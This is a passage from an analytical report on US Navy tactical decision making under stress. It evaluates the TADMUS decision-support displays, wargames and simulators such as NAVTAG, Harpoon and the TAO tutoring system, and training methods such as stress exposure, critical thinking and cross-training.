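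The main baseline experiment used six pairs of active-duty officers, each pair consisting of a captain and a TAO. After about 90 minutes of preparation, each pair worked through four scenarios. Each scenario lasted about 25 minutes and included 11 to 14 contacts of interest plus background traffic. The researchers transcribed everything the officers said and looked for "tactically significant" errors, meaning those that could cost lives or seriously embarrass the United States.

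They found an average of 14 such errors, apparently per scenario, ranging from 9 to 22. The officers took only about half of the actions the rules of engagement required. Most errors were omissions, such as doing nothing about an aircraft that had come close enough to fire at the ship.

Hutchins and colleagues classed another large group of errors as a loss of situational awareness, meaning a correct grasp of what is around the ship, what it means and what will happen next. They divided these errors as follows:

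| Type of error | Share of the group |
|---|---|
| Failing to take a needed action | 45% |
| Warning an aircraft wrongly | 29% |
| Other incorrect actions | 16% |
| Reporting incorrectly | 7% |
| Engaging an aircraft wrongly | 3% |

The omissions in this group included forgetting whether the ship had already warned an aircraft and failing to order "hold fire" when a contact turned away. One team dismissed an aircraft as harmless because it had passed its closest point to the ship, although it could still hit the ship with a missile.

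Many of the errors were procedural. Most of the wrongful warnings either went to aircraft that were still in their own country's airspace or used the wrong level of urgency. The wrongful engagements (3%) were two cases, both involving Mirage fighters, in which the officers fired before identifying or warning the aircraft. The researchers counted these as errors because the officers skipped those steps, and didn't conclude that the aircraft were harmless.

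Hutchins and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to limits of attention and memory. This is a reasonable reading of the transcripts, in which officers forgot what they had done and confused one contact with another. But the counts include no comparison between easy and hard scenarios, so we can't tell from them how many of the errors stress caused. Some officers may also have skipped a warning on purpose because they thought it would provoke the other side.

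### The decision support system

The laboratory then designed a set of displays around these errors. The version it tested had six modules.

| Module | What it showed | Error the designers wanted to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Current speed, height, course and other data, clearly labelled, with a threat assessment | Misreading or hunting for basic data |
| Track history | The contact's past height and distance as a line, with the range of its weapons and the ship's | Forgetting a trend, or taking a climb for a descent |
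| Response manager | The earliest and latest point for each planned action, and which ones the crew had taken | Forgetting a warning or defending the ship too late |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against each explanation, with the assumptions it needed | Clinging to the first explanation |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares showing how well each reading fitted a typical threat or non-threat | Judging from too few clues |
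| Track priority list and alerts | The most urgent contacts, in order, with the next action for each | Overlooking one contact while dealing with another |

The track history addressed the clearest failure on the *Vincennes*. An officer could see from a rising line that a contact was climbing, instead of having to remember two altitudes and subtract. The track summary, track history and response manager filled the top half of the screen and supported quick decisions about a single contact.

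The "basis for assessment" display was meant for cases that didn't fit a familiar pattern. For the aircraft approaching the *La Salle*, it might list the descent and the silence as evidence of a threat and the distress call as evidence against. Under "assumptions", it would show that for the aircraft to be a threat, it must be carrying a weapon and the call must be false. Hutchins and colleagues hoped that this would stop officers from basing a decision on only the convenient part of the evidence. The list of assumptions could also show the crew what to check next, since they might be able to test each one.

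The module relied on a questionable simplification, using a fixed set of possible conclusions and treating each piece of data as evidence for only one of them. The descent in this case fits both explanations, so listing it under "threat" gives it more weight than it deserves. The module's list also can't correct bad data. On the *Vincennes*, it would probably have shown the climb and the civil IFF code as evidence against a threat, which might have led someone to object. But it would also have shown the false military code as evidence for a threat, without marking it as doubtful.

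The designers tried to leave the decision with the officers. They preferred "status" displays, which show what is known, to "command" displays, which give instructions. They also let users see the raw data because officers in earlier trials had asked for it. But the system still labelled contacts as threats or non-threats and ranked them by urgency. These labels and rankings are mild recommendations, and officers can rely on them too much, which researchers call automation bias.

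### Did the displays help?

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, tested the displays with eight experienced command teams. Each team played two scenarios with its usual consoles and two with the new displays added, and the researchers varied the order to balance out practice effects. All 32 runs were crowded peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous contacts.

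Observers checked once a minute and found the captain or TAO looking at the new displays 66% of the time. At set moments, they asked the team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five experts. Early and midway through a scenario, teams with the displays named significantly more of the critical contacts than teams without them. By the end, the teams showed no clear difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts had become obvious.

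Teams with the displays were also significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against an imminent threat. They issued warnings and aimed fire-control radars at aircraft about as often as before. They talked less, mainly because they no longer had to ask each other for sensor data. About a fifth of all messages were still attempts to clear up confusion. The displays reduced questions about a contact's speed, height and radar signals, but not about its position on the map, which this version didn't show.

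The officers liked the system, rating its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use at 4.16 out of 5. However, they did not like the comparison to normal values or use it as intended, so the designers dropped it. This counts slightly against the theory, because that module copied the matching process that officers supposedly use most. Officers seem to have preferred a clear picture of the aircraft's behaviour and to have done the matching themselves.

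The results are encouraging, but the evidence has several weaknesses. A plain line showing a climb seems unlikely to be worse than a column of numbers, but the study tested only eight teams. The statistical test on exchanges of sensor data has fifteen degrees of freedom, which implies sixteen pairs of observations, and results from the same team are not independent. The researchers could not measure each module separately, so the benefit may have come from only two or three of them. They were also testing their own design, and the officers knew when they were using it.

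Nobody in the laboratory was in danger, and a 25-minute scenario can't reproduce a long watch. The displays took their data directly from the computer that ran the scenario, but at sea the data would come from sensors that can fail. The test therefore gives better evidence about workload than about fear, fatigue or faulty equipment.

More importantly, Morrison and colleagues don't report whether the displays reduced mistaken shots at friendly or neutral aircraft. Officers thought the basis for assessment would help prevent such shots, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a count of them would be. The measured improvement was in defending the ship, which addresses the *Stark*'s error more directly than the *Vincennes*'s. Mistaken shots were rare even in the baseline experiment, so a study would need far more than 32 runs to detect a change.

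### What reached the fleet

The laboratory used the officers' comments to build a second version. It put a map and the other modules on two touch screens, and an arrow beside each contact's data showed whether the contact was climbing or descending. The arrow was very close to what Admiral Crowe had asked for after the *Vincennes* investigation.

*A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) tested the new version against three targets. Users were supposed to complete 90% of their tasks, find the system at least somewhat easy to use, and be at least somewhat satisfied with it. The system met only the satisfaction target. All the participants said they enjoyed working with it despite the two missed targets, so ratings alone are not enough to judge it. Schmorrow, a Navy lieutenant, ran the study with resources from Morrison, so it was not fully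 independent of the designers.

The last TADMUS experiment combined the displays with some of the programme's training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. The participants were students at the Surface Warfare Officers School, who were less experienced than the earlier command teams. By mid-1999 half of the teams had finished, and the researchers were still analysing the data. Because the two groups differed in both displays and training, the researchers could not tell which had helped if the first group did better. Five teams had used the displays without the training in 1998, mainly to refine the procedure.

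The Navy planned a shipboard test for 1999, but there is no clear public evidence that the complete system entered regular service. Parts of it went into another research project, the Multi-Modal Watchstation, a console meant to let fewer people run air defence from the CIC. Johnston and colleagues list the display components, scenarios and methods for scoring teams among the things TADMUS passed on.

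The new project also changed the purpose of the displays, which TADMUS had used to give a full team more time to think. A navy that uses the displays to reduce the team may save money, but it loses some of that time and has fewer people in the room who might notice if the captain is wrong.

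## What could NAVTAG and later simulators teach?

Better displays are of little use to an officer who doesn't know what a radar signal means or how far an enemy's missiles reach. A TAO also needs to recognise patterns and get the right information from a team before time runs out. The US Navy has built games and simulators to train these skills since at least the 1960s, but most give good practice in only one or two skills and little in the others.

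### From paper games to NAVTAG

Large simulators came before small ones. In the late 1960s the U.S. Naval Institute described a trainer at a naval air station in Georgia in which one computer sent up to 128 simulated targets to nine mock-ups of a CIC. Teams could practise air defence, anti-submarine warfare and electronic warfare together, but they had to travel to the trainer.

Officers at the Navy's schools looked for training games that could be played aboard ship. *An antisubmarine warfare training war game* (Coyle, 1978) contains rules for a two-sided manual game that captains could use to train junior officers. In *Innovations for Navy War Gaming in the 1980's*, Taylor (1980), an Army officer at the Naval War College, proposed a board game for every wardroom, based on the ship's own mission. Taylor wanted players to have limited missiles and imperfect information, and complained about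 games with endless supplies and perfect flying weather.

In the 1970s the Navy introduced a manual game, SEATAG (Sea Control Tactical Analysis Game), for trying out tactics. NAVTAG, the Naval Tactical Game, was the computer version. It ran on three linked microcomputers, one for the Soviet side (Red), one for the American side (Blue) and one for the game controllers. Its classified database covered mainly American and Soviet ships, submarines, aircraft and weapons. Coleman and Johnston, in *Application of Commercial Personal Computer Games to Support Naval Training Requirements*, call NAVTAG the first computer-based tactical game that the Navy used broadly for training.

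By 1985, officers at the Surface Warfare Officers School and midshipmen at the Naval Academy were using NAVTAG to study basic tactics, according to *An Introduction to Wargaming and Its Uses* (Perla and Barrett, 1985). Admirals and their staffs had a much bigger system at the Naval War College, with more than 20 separate command centres.

### One turn of the game

NAVTAG players took turns choosing actions from menus. The Navy kept the details secret, so the following example turn uses invented numbers.

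1. The controllers put an American destroyer in the North Atlantic and a Soviet bomber 200 nautical miles away. Each player knows only that an enemy is somewhere in the area.
2. The Blue player goes through menus for course, speed, sensors and weapons, and chooses to sail west with the radar off and the receivers listening.
3. The Red player goes through similar menus and chooses to fly towards the middle of the area at 480 knots with the search radar on.
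4. The computer advances the game by three minutes, which brings the bomber 24 miles closer. It then works out what each side could have detected. Blue learns the direction and type of the bomber's radar but not its distance. Red is still too far away to find the destroyer.
5. Blue has to choose again. Switching on the destroyer's radar would show where the bomber is, but the bomber's crew could detect the signal and learn where the destroyer is.

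If the bomber's missiles reach 150 miles, it will be close enough to fire in two more turns. A Blue player who recognises the radar and remembers the missiles' range can plan for this, but one who doesn't may spend both turns waiting for better information.

### What players could learn from it

Coleman and Johnston credit NAVTAG with teaching tactics and making students familiar with enemy ships, aircraft and weapons. Perla and Barrett explain why a game might do this better than a lecture. A student may have learned a missile's speed, the ship's radar horizon and its launchers' rate of fire as separate facts, and may even know that the ship would have less than a minute to react. Commanding a ship under attack in a game lets the student work out what those facts mean together.

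Both accounts are plausible, but neither includes a test of what NAVTAG players had learned. A fair test would have been difficult. Perla and Barrett point out that players' decisions differ each time, so nobody can replay a wargame with only the luck changed. A student who wins may have had better tactics or a worse opponent.

NAVTAG was weakest on time pressure. A player could spend ten minutes on a turn that represented three, whereas the team in the earlier sea-skimming example has about 25 seconds to decide. Taking turns also left one side waiting while the other chose. Coleman and Johnston say that this and the lack of real graphics made the game less realistic and made it hard to keep students interested.

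NAVTAG also gave little practice in team communication. The player received typed results from a computer, with no tired operator giving the wrong track number and nobody shouting over a voice circuit. Other wargames had similar problems. Perla and Barrett thought that poor imitation of communications was perhaps the most artificial feature of wargames, apart from the absence of real forces and real shooting. Even the War College's elaborate system had only a handful of circuits, and game circuits were usually more reliable than real ones, such as the overloaded circuit on the *Vincennes*.

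The two authors also quote Admiral Arleigh Burke's remark that "nobody can actually duplicate the strain" on a commander making decisions in combat. They still thought games could give useful practice in the intellectual part of the job, such as assessing a situation quickly, weighing advice and changing a plan.

### Larry Bond and Harpoon

Larry Bond was a junior officer when he wrote Harpoon, NAVTAG's best-known descendant. In a Foreign Policy interview that Isegoria reposted, he recalled that NAVTAG was hard to distribute because it was classified. He based his own training game on unclassified sources so that a ship's officers "could leave the game lying around", and he kept the rules simple because most naval officers didn't play wargames.

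Accounts of when Larry Bond first encountered NAVTAG give dates from 1975 to 1980. Bond's website makes both ends unlikely. He joined the Navy in 1975, finished officer school in 1976 and then spent four years on a destroyer. Harpoon came out in 1980, in April according to the interview, and Baker's *Retrospective of Harpoon, the Tabletop Game* says that Bond and his shipmates on the destroyer *McKean* tested it for two years, so he must have known NAVTAG by about 1978. Baker dates the encounter to 1976, and Rocky Mountain Navy's *#Wargame Wednesday* (2020) gives the same year for Bond's wish to make a training aid. That is possible, but very early for a game on three linked microcomputers. Bond may have seen an early version, or the date may be a year or two out.

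Harpoon became a commercial success, first on paper and from 1989 on home computers. It had less effect on the Navy. Around 1999 naval training commands were evaluating a computer version along with other commercial games, but Rocky Mountain Navy wrote in 2020 that Harpoon was not widely used in the Navy. The same post mentions another wargame that officers played in the wardroom of the submarine *Ohio*, much as Taylor had proposed forty years before.

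Commercial games solved some of NAVTAG's problems. Coleman and Johnston report that the games cost $40 or less, had detailed moving graphics and often let several people play at once over a network. The Naval Academy was making one of them, Jane's Fleet Command, the centrepiece of its tactics course. Some games also had "cheats" such as unlimited ammunition, and a student who practised with those could learn habits that would fail at sea, which trainers call negative training.

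Coleman and Johnston concede that few studies had shown that such games improved performance, even though Coleman worked for a company that developed them. Their most vivid example of success is an ensign who scored exceptionally well in flight training after many hours with Microsoft Flight Simulator. This one case is weak evidence, since a student keen enough to practise that much at home might have done well anyway.

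### Memory drills for TAOs

A TAO student also had thousands of facts to memorise. In the early 1980s the course at the Fleet Combat Training Center on the Pacific coast lasted six weeks. Students had to learn which radars and missiles each Soviet ship carried and how far and fast the missiles flew, and they had to learn the same about American forces. *Development of a Computer-Based Tactical Gaming System* (Crawford and Hollan, 1983) describes a set of computer games for learning the Soviet facts.

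The software stored facts as a network of objects and links, such as a class of ship that "has" a certain radar. It could then make up its own questions, so nobody had to write each one. There were seven activities:

| Activity | What the student did |
|---|---|
| Flash | Answered quick questions, with or without a list of choices |
| Twenty questions | Asked yes-or-no questions to find the item the computer had picked |
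| Concentration | Matched items that had something in common |
| Constraints | Narrowed a list of objects by what they shared |
| Matrix | Filled in a table, for example of ships and their radars |
| Show | Looked up everything stored about an item |
| Picture quiz | Identified ships or their parts from drawings |

Constraints came closest to a TAO's work. Suppose the ship's receivers pick up a radar that four classes of Soviet ship carry. A second signal fits only two of those classes, and a third fits only one. A student who knows the equipment can identify the class without seeing the ship. This exercises knowledge and a simple kind of pattern recognition.

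Students rated the game Constraints lower than the others, although an experienced TAO had suggested it. They wanted to pass the school's tests, which required them to recall facts, and they had no time for anything else. Most of them didn't care about their game scores, which surprised the researchers, who had expected competition to motivate them.

The games were available to 54 students in three classes, and about half used them. Most users who rated the games called them "effective". But Crawford and Hollan had not yet measured whether the games improved learning, and the users tended to be students who already had the highest marks or some computer experience. A simple comparison of users with non-users would therefore have made the games look better than they were.

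Even perfect recall would not prepare an officer for much of the decision to shoot. The drills had no simulated team and no approaching missile. Their main database covered only Soviet equipment, so "airliner" was never the right answer. The researchers also loaded the software with South American geography to show that it could work with other subjects, so an instructor could have added air routes, civil IFF codes and the usual altitudes of airliners.

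### The tutoring system

In early 1999 the Surface Warfare Officers School introduced a tutoring program that let a student practise the TAO's whole job alone at a desk. Stottler and Vinkavich, in *Tactical Action Officer Intelligent Tutoring System (TAO ITS)*, say that TAO students at the time got only about 40 hours in simulators during three months of training. Instructors had to choose the simulator exercises, watch the students and explain their mistakes, and the program was meant to do some of this work.

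The program simulated the people around the TAO. The student used one part of the screen to control weapons and others to direct aircraft, steer the ship and operate the radar and sonar. Messages from the simulated crew appeared as text and were spoken in a synthetic voice. Each ship and aircraft followed its own instructions, which the student couldn't see. A hostile plane might search for the student's ship, attack if it found the ship, and react if the student challenged it.

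An instructor linked each scenario to principles the student should apply, and wrote patterns of events and actions that would show whether the student had applied them. For example, one principle might be to warn an unidentified aircraft before engaging it. The program would search its record of the scenario for an approaching aircraft, a warning and a shot, in that order. At the end, it marked correct decisions with a green circle and mistakes or omissions with a red one. The student could then replay the scenario, read about the principle, or let the program choose another scenario that tested the same weakness.

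This kind of scoring may have nothing to mark if a student turns away from the aircraft early and never comes close enough to need a warning. Stottler and Vinkavich acknowledge that in free play a scenario may not test the principle it was written for. The marks also depend on what the experts thought to look for. Students could at least record an objection for their instructor if the program contradicted what the school had taught them.

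The reported gains are mostly in opportunities to practise and in students' opinions of the system. Lieutenant Commander Gene Black, the school's lead Aegis instructor, said that it gave students "ten times the tactical decision-making opportunity" of existing systems. Black had championed the program, and his estimate of how many decisions students could practise doesn't show that they decided better afterwards. In June 1999 twelve students filled in a survey after a classroom demonstration. Eleven liked the system as a classroom aid and one was neutral, and all twelve liked it for studying alone.

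Stottler's company built the system and Vinkavich taught at the school, so neither was a neutral judge. They also cite a review in which intelligent tutors helped students more than twice as much as ordinary training software. But the review covered only three intelligent tutors, compared with 233 ordinary courses, and provides no direct evidence about TAOs.

Stottler and Vinkavich conclude from the reactions that a simulator does not need to look realistic to teach thinking skills. This may well be true of choosing a weapon or deciding when to send a warning, though a survey of opinions is weak support for it. The conclusion is less convincing for the errors on the *Vincennes*, where the layout of the displays and the noise on the circuit contributed to the problem. A simulated crew that always reports clearly also gives the TAO little practice in doubting reports.

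Stottler and colleagues describe a later version that tried to cover more of the job. It was a tutor built on a PC-based training system called PORTS, for officers who had to operate a console, communicate and oversee the watch team as well as make tactical decisions.

### Learning in a simulated CIC

To practise working with people, a student needs other people or a very good imitation of them. The Navy's schools have also used the Multi-Mission Tactical Trainer, in which instructors grade a student TAO with a scoring matrix. A matrix of this kind breaks the job into items, such as identifying a contact, reporting to the captain and choosing a weapon, and the instructor marks each one. This is fairer than judging a student by whether the ship survived, because a poor decision can end well by luck.

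By 2021 the Navy also had a nine-week Aegis TAO course, with at least 80% of it in a simulated CIC. Assuming 40 hours of instruction a week, that is at least 288 hours, about seven times the simulator time that Stottler and Vinkavich reported for the course in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the two courses differ in content. That much simulator time lets students practise listening to several people at once over a headset, asking for missing facts and giving clear orders.

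Full-scale simulators also put the team under time pressure, since a simulated missile can fly as fast as a real one. They are expensive and need instructors and support staff. If students or instructors play the watch team, its habits and weaknesses will differ from those of the real team on the student's next ship. Taylor raised a related objection to fleet wargames in 1980, writing that when deputies sat in for busy senior officers, the game trained only the deputies.

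Training the real team together avoids this. Ships can feed simulated contacts into their own consoles in port, and the Navy has built large shore trainers in San Diego and Norfolk where a ship's team can practise air and missile defence along with anti-submarine warfare. Both let the team train on familiar equipment. The team still knows that the missiles are not real, and controlled tests of stress training could measure how much this changes its decisions.

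These games have had computer-controlled opponents for decades. Perla and Barrett mentioned work at RAND in 1985 on replacing human players with expert systems, and doubted that the result was still a wargame. The commercial games of the 1990s had computer-controlled ships that could defend themselves, so students could practise without an instructor playing the enemy. It is unclear from public accounts whether TAO courses in 2025 and 2026 used opponents or tutors based on newer machine learning.

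Such systems could help most with what older simulators did badly. A language model could play a frightened pilot with poor English, or an operator who insists that a climbing aircraft is diving. A student practising alone would then experience some of the confusion of a real CIC. An opponent trained only to beat the student would be less useful for practising restraint, because it would presumably attack whenever it could.

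### Rewarding the decision not to fire

In a game between Red and Blue, every contact that isn't on the player's side belongs to the enemy. The player may not know where the enemy is or what type of ship it has. A shot at a confirmed Red contact can be wasteful or badly timed, but it is never morally or legally wrong. In the earlier formula, the probability that the contact is hostile is 100%, so no reasonable threshold would stop the player from firing.

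Adding airliners to an exercise doesn't help much if they don't affect the score. In an invented example, each student faces 4 attackers and 16 airliners. Destroying an attacker earns 10 points, and letting one through loses 50. One student fires at everything. Another waits for more evidence, which spares 14 of the airliners but lets one attacker through.

| Penalty for each airliner shot down | Student who fires at everything | Student who waits for evidence |
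|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | −20 |
| 5 points | −40 | −30 |
| 50 points | −760 | −120 |

With no penalty, the student who shot down 16 airliners wins easily. With a 5-point penalty, the cautious student is slightly ahead, and with a 50-point penalty, far ahead. Like any rule for firing, the scoring sets how much one error counts relative to the other, and students who want to do well will learn whatever weighting the designer chose.

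The mix of scenarios matters as well as the points. A student who spends 40 hours in a simulator, with an attack in each one-hour scenario, sees 40 attacks in a few months. By contrast, none of the 150 challenges to aircraft in the month before the *Vincennes* disaster ended in a shootdown. If officers decide mostly by recognition, a course made up of attacks could teach a new TAO too few patterns of harmless behaviour.

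Navies can reasonably answer that simulators should concentrate on attacks, because officers see plenty of harmless aircraft at sea and almost never see an attack. The *Stark*'s crew, for example, didn't need a simulator to show them more harmless flights. But a student who meets only harmless contacts at sea and only attacks at school may learn to tell the two apart by whether they are at sea or at school.

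A better exercise would begin the same way in every run but vary what the aircraft turns out to be. The aircraft takes off from an airport that both airliners and fighters use, flies towards the ship and doesn't answer the first warning. In some runs it is an airliner that climbs steadily along its route, and in others it is a fighter that levels off and turns on a targeting radar. The student can't pass by always firing or always waiting, so has to look for evidence that distinguishes the airliner from the fighter.

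The tools for this have existed for decades. Coleman and Johnston note that the scenario editors in commercial games let instructors add neutral ships and aircraft. The patterns in the TAO tutoring system could, in principle, have checked whether a student looked at the aircraft's height twice before firing, and marked the student down if not, even when the target was hostile. This would fit Perla and Barrett's view that wargames are better for studying how people decide than for calculating who wins.

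Some of the difficulty of holding fire would remain. A student in a simulator knows that something will probably happen and that an instructor is watching how they handle it. On a long, quiet watch at sea, a TAO also has to avoid becoming eager to find a threat. Instructors could imitate this with long sessions in which nothing attacks, but those would take simulator time that students also need for practising against missiles.

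## Which training methods improve decisions under stress?

Simulator time is most useful if someone has worked out what officers should practise. Psychologists in the training half of the TADMUS programme tested several methods, which taught people to manage stress, teams to coordinate better, or officers to question a first impression. Most of the methods improved what the researchers measured, but that rarely included whether officers fired at the right contacts.

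### Stress exposure training

In stress exposure training, people first learn how stress affects the body and judgment. They then practise ways of coping, such as relaxing tense muscles or turning their attention from a worry to the next task. Finally, they use these skills in exercises that gradually become more stressful. The method grew out of stress inoculation training, which therapists developed in the early 1970s to treat phobias.

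*Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris) describes a computer lesson that presents two versions of an incident in a CIC. In the first, the data link fails, the TAO demands to know why, and the person responsible for the equipment shouts at the operators. Everyone gets upset, and the team waits for directions that don't come. In the second, the same person relaxes their neck muscles, tells themselves they can handle the problem, and asks the others what happened. They learn that the link's frequency has changed and restore the connection.

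The evidence for stress inoculation training comes mostly from outside the Navy. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 controlled studies with a total of 1,837 participants. Training correlated with lower anxiety about a specific task (0.51), lower general anxiety at the time (0.37) and better performance (0.30). If the groups were equal in size and scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that the average trained person outperformed about 73% of untrained people.

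That is a useful gain, but the training calmed people more than it improved their work. The performance figure also rests on only eleven comparisons, one of them outside a laboratory. Acting out the stressful task improved performance much more than imagining it (0.48 against 0.16), and small groups gained more than large ones. Extra sessions made no clear difference. Surprisingly, trainers without doctorates got better results than those with them, which is useful for a navy that relies on petty officers and lieutenants to teach.

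The main finding has held up fairly well. More recent research on training under pressure, in fields such as sport and law enforcement, found an average benefit of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, excluding one extreme result. Both novices and experienced people improved. But researchers still have few measurements from real emergencies.

### Team adaptation and coordination training

People in a CIC can ask each other for what they need when pressure is light, but asking takes too long when it is heavy. A good team then passes on information before anyone requests it, and people with time to spare help those who are overloaded. This works only if everyone understands the situation the same way.

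The Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training (TACT) experiment tested whether teams could learn to work this way. Green (1994) analysed the results in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*. Green, a student at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, also took part in the experiment. Six of the twelve teams were from Monterey and six were from the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport. Each Monterey team had four supporting members and a TAO with considerable experience in a real CIC.

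Every team had two hours of introductory training and then played one low-stress and one high-stress air-defence scenario set in the Persian Gulf. The designers raised the stress by adding contacts and making the information about them more ambiguous. The teams then split into three groups:

- The control teams received no significant training.
- The TACT teams learned to recognise signs of stress and adapt to them, watched videos of good and bad teamwork, and practised in two more scenarios.
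- The remaining teams had the same training, and a prompt every three minutes for the TAO to tell everyone how he or she saw the situation. Their members also learned how to use these reports.

All the teams then played another low-stress and another high-stress scenario. Two observers scored each run from 1 to 7 on 12 aspects of performance and 15 aspects of teamwork. The average scores were:

| Group | Performance before | Performance after | Teamwork before | Teamwork after |
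|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| TACT | 3.56 | 4.28 | 3.54 | 4.26 |
| TACT with situation reports | 4.69 | 5.52 | 4.56 | 5.42 |

After allowing for the teams' earlier scores, Green found that training had a statistically significant effect on both performance (p = 0.011) and teamwork (p = 0.008). The level of stress had no significant effect on either (p = 0.40 and 0.39).

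The experiment is therefore evidence that training improved the teams, but not that it protected them from stress, because the "high-stress" scenarios did not clearly worsen anyone's performance. Green doubted that any laboratory could reproduce the stress of being at sea. He wrote that a single unidentified aircraft on a threatening course could be as stressful for a real crew as five aircraft and half a dozen surface craft.

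The evidence for the training itself also has weaknesses. The trained teams had two extra practice scenarios, which may explain some of their improvement. The analysis treated each team's low-stress and high-stress scores as separate evidence, so twelve teams supplied 24 results. Different observers scored the teams at the two schools, and the Monterey observers gave higher marks on average. The teams with situation reports were more than a point ahead before training began, and Green did not test whether the reports added anything to the basic course.

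Situation reports also risk spreading an error. If the TAO of the *Vincennes* had announced every three minutes that an F-14 was approaching, the whole team would have shared the same wrong picture. Green recommended teaching operators that the report is not meant to silence them and that they should speak up when they disagree.

### Critical-thinking training

Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, describe a course that teaches officers to test the stories they build about a contact. Assuming the story is true, the officer works out what should already have happened and what should happen next, then looks for conflicting evidence and tries to explain it. If the story needs too many doubtful assumptions, the officer builds another. Meanwhile, the officer prepares for the possibility that the preferred story is wrong.

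One exercise uses an imaginary crystal ball that is never wrong. The ball tells the officer that the assessment is false even though all the observations are true, and the officer has to explain how that could be. The ball then rejects that explanation and asks for another.

Cohen and colleagues based the course on interviews with officers about real incidents. In one, an aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and not answering IFF. This looked like an attack, except that the aircraft was slow. The anti-air warfare coordinator looked for reasons why an attacker would fly slowly. The pilot might be looking for the ship by eye, but the aircraft was flying in a straight line rather than a search pattern. Someone ashore might have told the pilot where the ship was, but the aircraft wasn't heading directly for it. The pilot might be searching by radar, but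 the aircraft's radar was silent. The only explanation left was that the pilot planned to fire blind, which the officer thought unlikely. He held fire and pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. The pilot immediately switched on the transponder, which identified the aircraft as friendly.

The course also teaches when not to do this. Officers should act at once unless they can safely wait, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unusual. They can't safely wait when they have only 25 seconds left to fire at a sea-skimming missile. All three conditions may hold for an aircraft that is several minutes away and doesn't match the airline schedule. Experienced officers also estimated the available time more carefully, considering the distance at which an enemy had actually fired in the past as well as the maximum range in the manual.

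The researchers tested the course twice. In Newport, 40 officers took a 90-minute version, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed difficulties in their jobs. Both groups played one scenario before their session and another after it. Each scenario stopped three times so that the officers could write down what they thought a contact intended and what evidence conflicted with a given explanation. The trained officers found 1.4 pieces of conflicting evidence per stop and the others 0.9, a significant difference. The trained officers were also about twice as likely to set conditions in advance for opening fire (13% against 6%). They came up with slightly more alternative explanations, but this difference could have been due to chance.

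Most importantly, 77% of the trained officers agreed with an expert about the contact's intent in one of the two scenarios, compared with 43% of the untrained officers. The contact in that scenario might have been on a rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. Untrained officers tended to call it hostile, while trained officers, like the expert, were more inclined to offer help, although the differences in their actions were not statistically significant. In the other scenario, training made no difference to agreement with the expert.

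In the second test, 35 officers at Monterey took a longer course over two weeks. They found 58% more conflicting evidence after the course than before, and in one scenario their agreement with the expert rose from 60% to 81%. This test had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

These are the most relevant TADMUS results for an officer facing an ambiguous aircraft, but they come from the people who designed the course. The "expert" was the retired officer who had written the scenarios. The participants couldn't fire, and they answered while the action was paused. The questions also prompted them to look for conflicting evidence, so the tests show that they could do it when asked, but not that they would remember to in a crisis.

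Confidence did not fall in either test, which is some evidence against the reasonable worry that such training makes officers hesitate. In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues report the same result from a test with Army officers. A more serious worry is that practice in explaining away conflicting evidence could make officers better at defending a mistake, especially if they are too hurried to count their assumptions.

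### Cross-training and speaking up

In cross-training, team members learn one another's jobs. For example, an identification supervisor who has practiced the TAO's job would know what the TAO's screens don't show, such as whether a contact is climbing or descending, and might report it without being asked.

*The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning* (Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 1996) found that cross-training improved teamwork, communication and performance. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the effect did not depend on how busy the teams were. *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues, 1998) then tested 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task and found that rotating people through the positions worked well. *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues) reported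 two further experiments, with 45 and 49 teams, in which cross-training gave team members a more similar understanding of how they should work together.

The benefit of cross-training seems to depend on actually doing the other job. In a 2000 study by Nancy Cooke and colleagues, summarised in UC San Diego's *cross training*, full cross-training helped somewhat, but a shorter version that taught only the concepts helped little. Rotating people through every position takes time, so a crew with only weeks together might reasonably train for their own jobs first.

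Assertiveness training addresses a different problem, which is that people who have the right information don't always press it. *Training Team Performance-related Assertiveness* describes an experiment with 60 college students. Attitude training and skills training both made the students more favourable towards speaking up, but only practice with feedback changed their behaviour. A lecture on forceful backup may therefore persuade a crew that objecting is a good idea without making anyone more likely to object. College students working with their peers also have less to lose by speaking up than a petty officer who contradicts a captain.

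The *Vincennes* incident shows why assertiveness isn't enough. The petty officer who shouted that the aircraft was descending was probably the most assertive person in the room, and he was wrong. The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" was right but did not give a reason that others could check. Teaching people to state their evidence would help more, because anyone with a console could confirm or correct a report such as "my display shows 12,000 feet and rising".

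### Guided team debriefs

A debrief can bring these skills together. In the version Johnston and colleagues describe, observers write down examples of good and bad teamwork during a scenario. An instructor then replays the scenario, pausing at the important decisions, and the team discusses what it knew and what it should have done. One such decision arises when an aircraft gets close enough to fire while still in its own country's airspace, but the rules bar the crew from warning it until it leaves. The team can plan in advance how to handle this.

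Next, the instructor asks the team to find its own examples of how members passed information, helped each other, took the initiative and spoke on the circuit. The team chooses what to improve, then plays a second scenario. This time the student acting as captain leads the debrief, and the instructors comment on how well it went. The replay also shows everyone what the captain and TAO could see on their displays, a modest form of cross-training.

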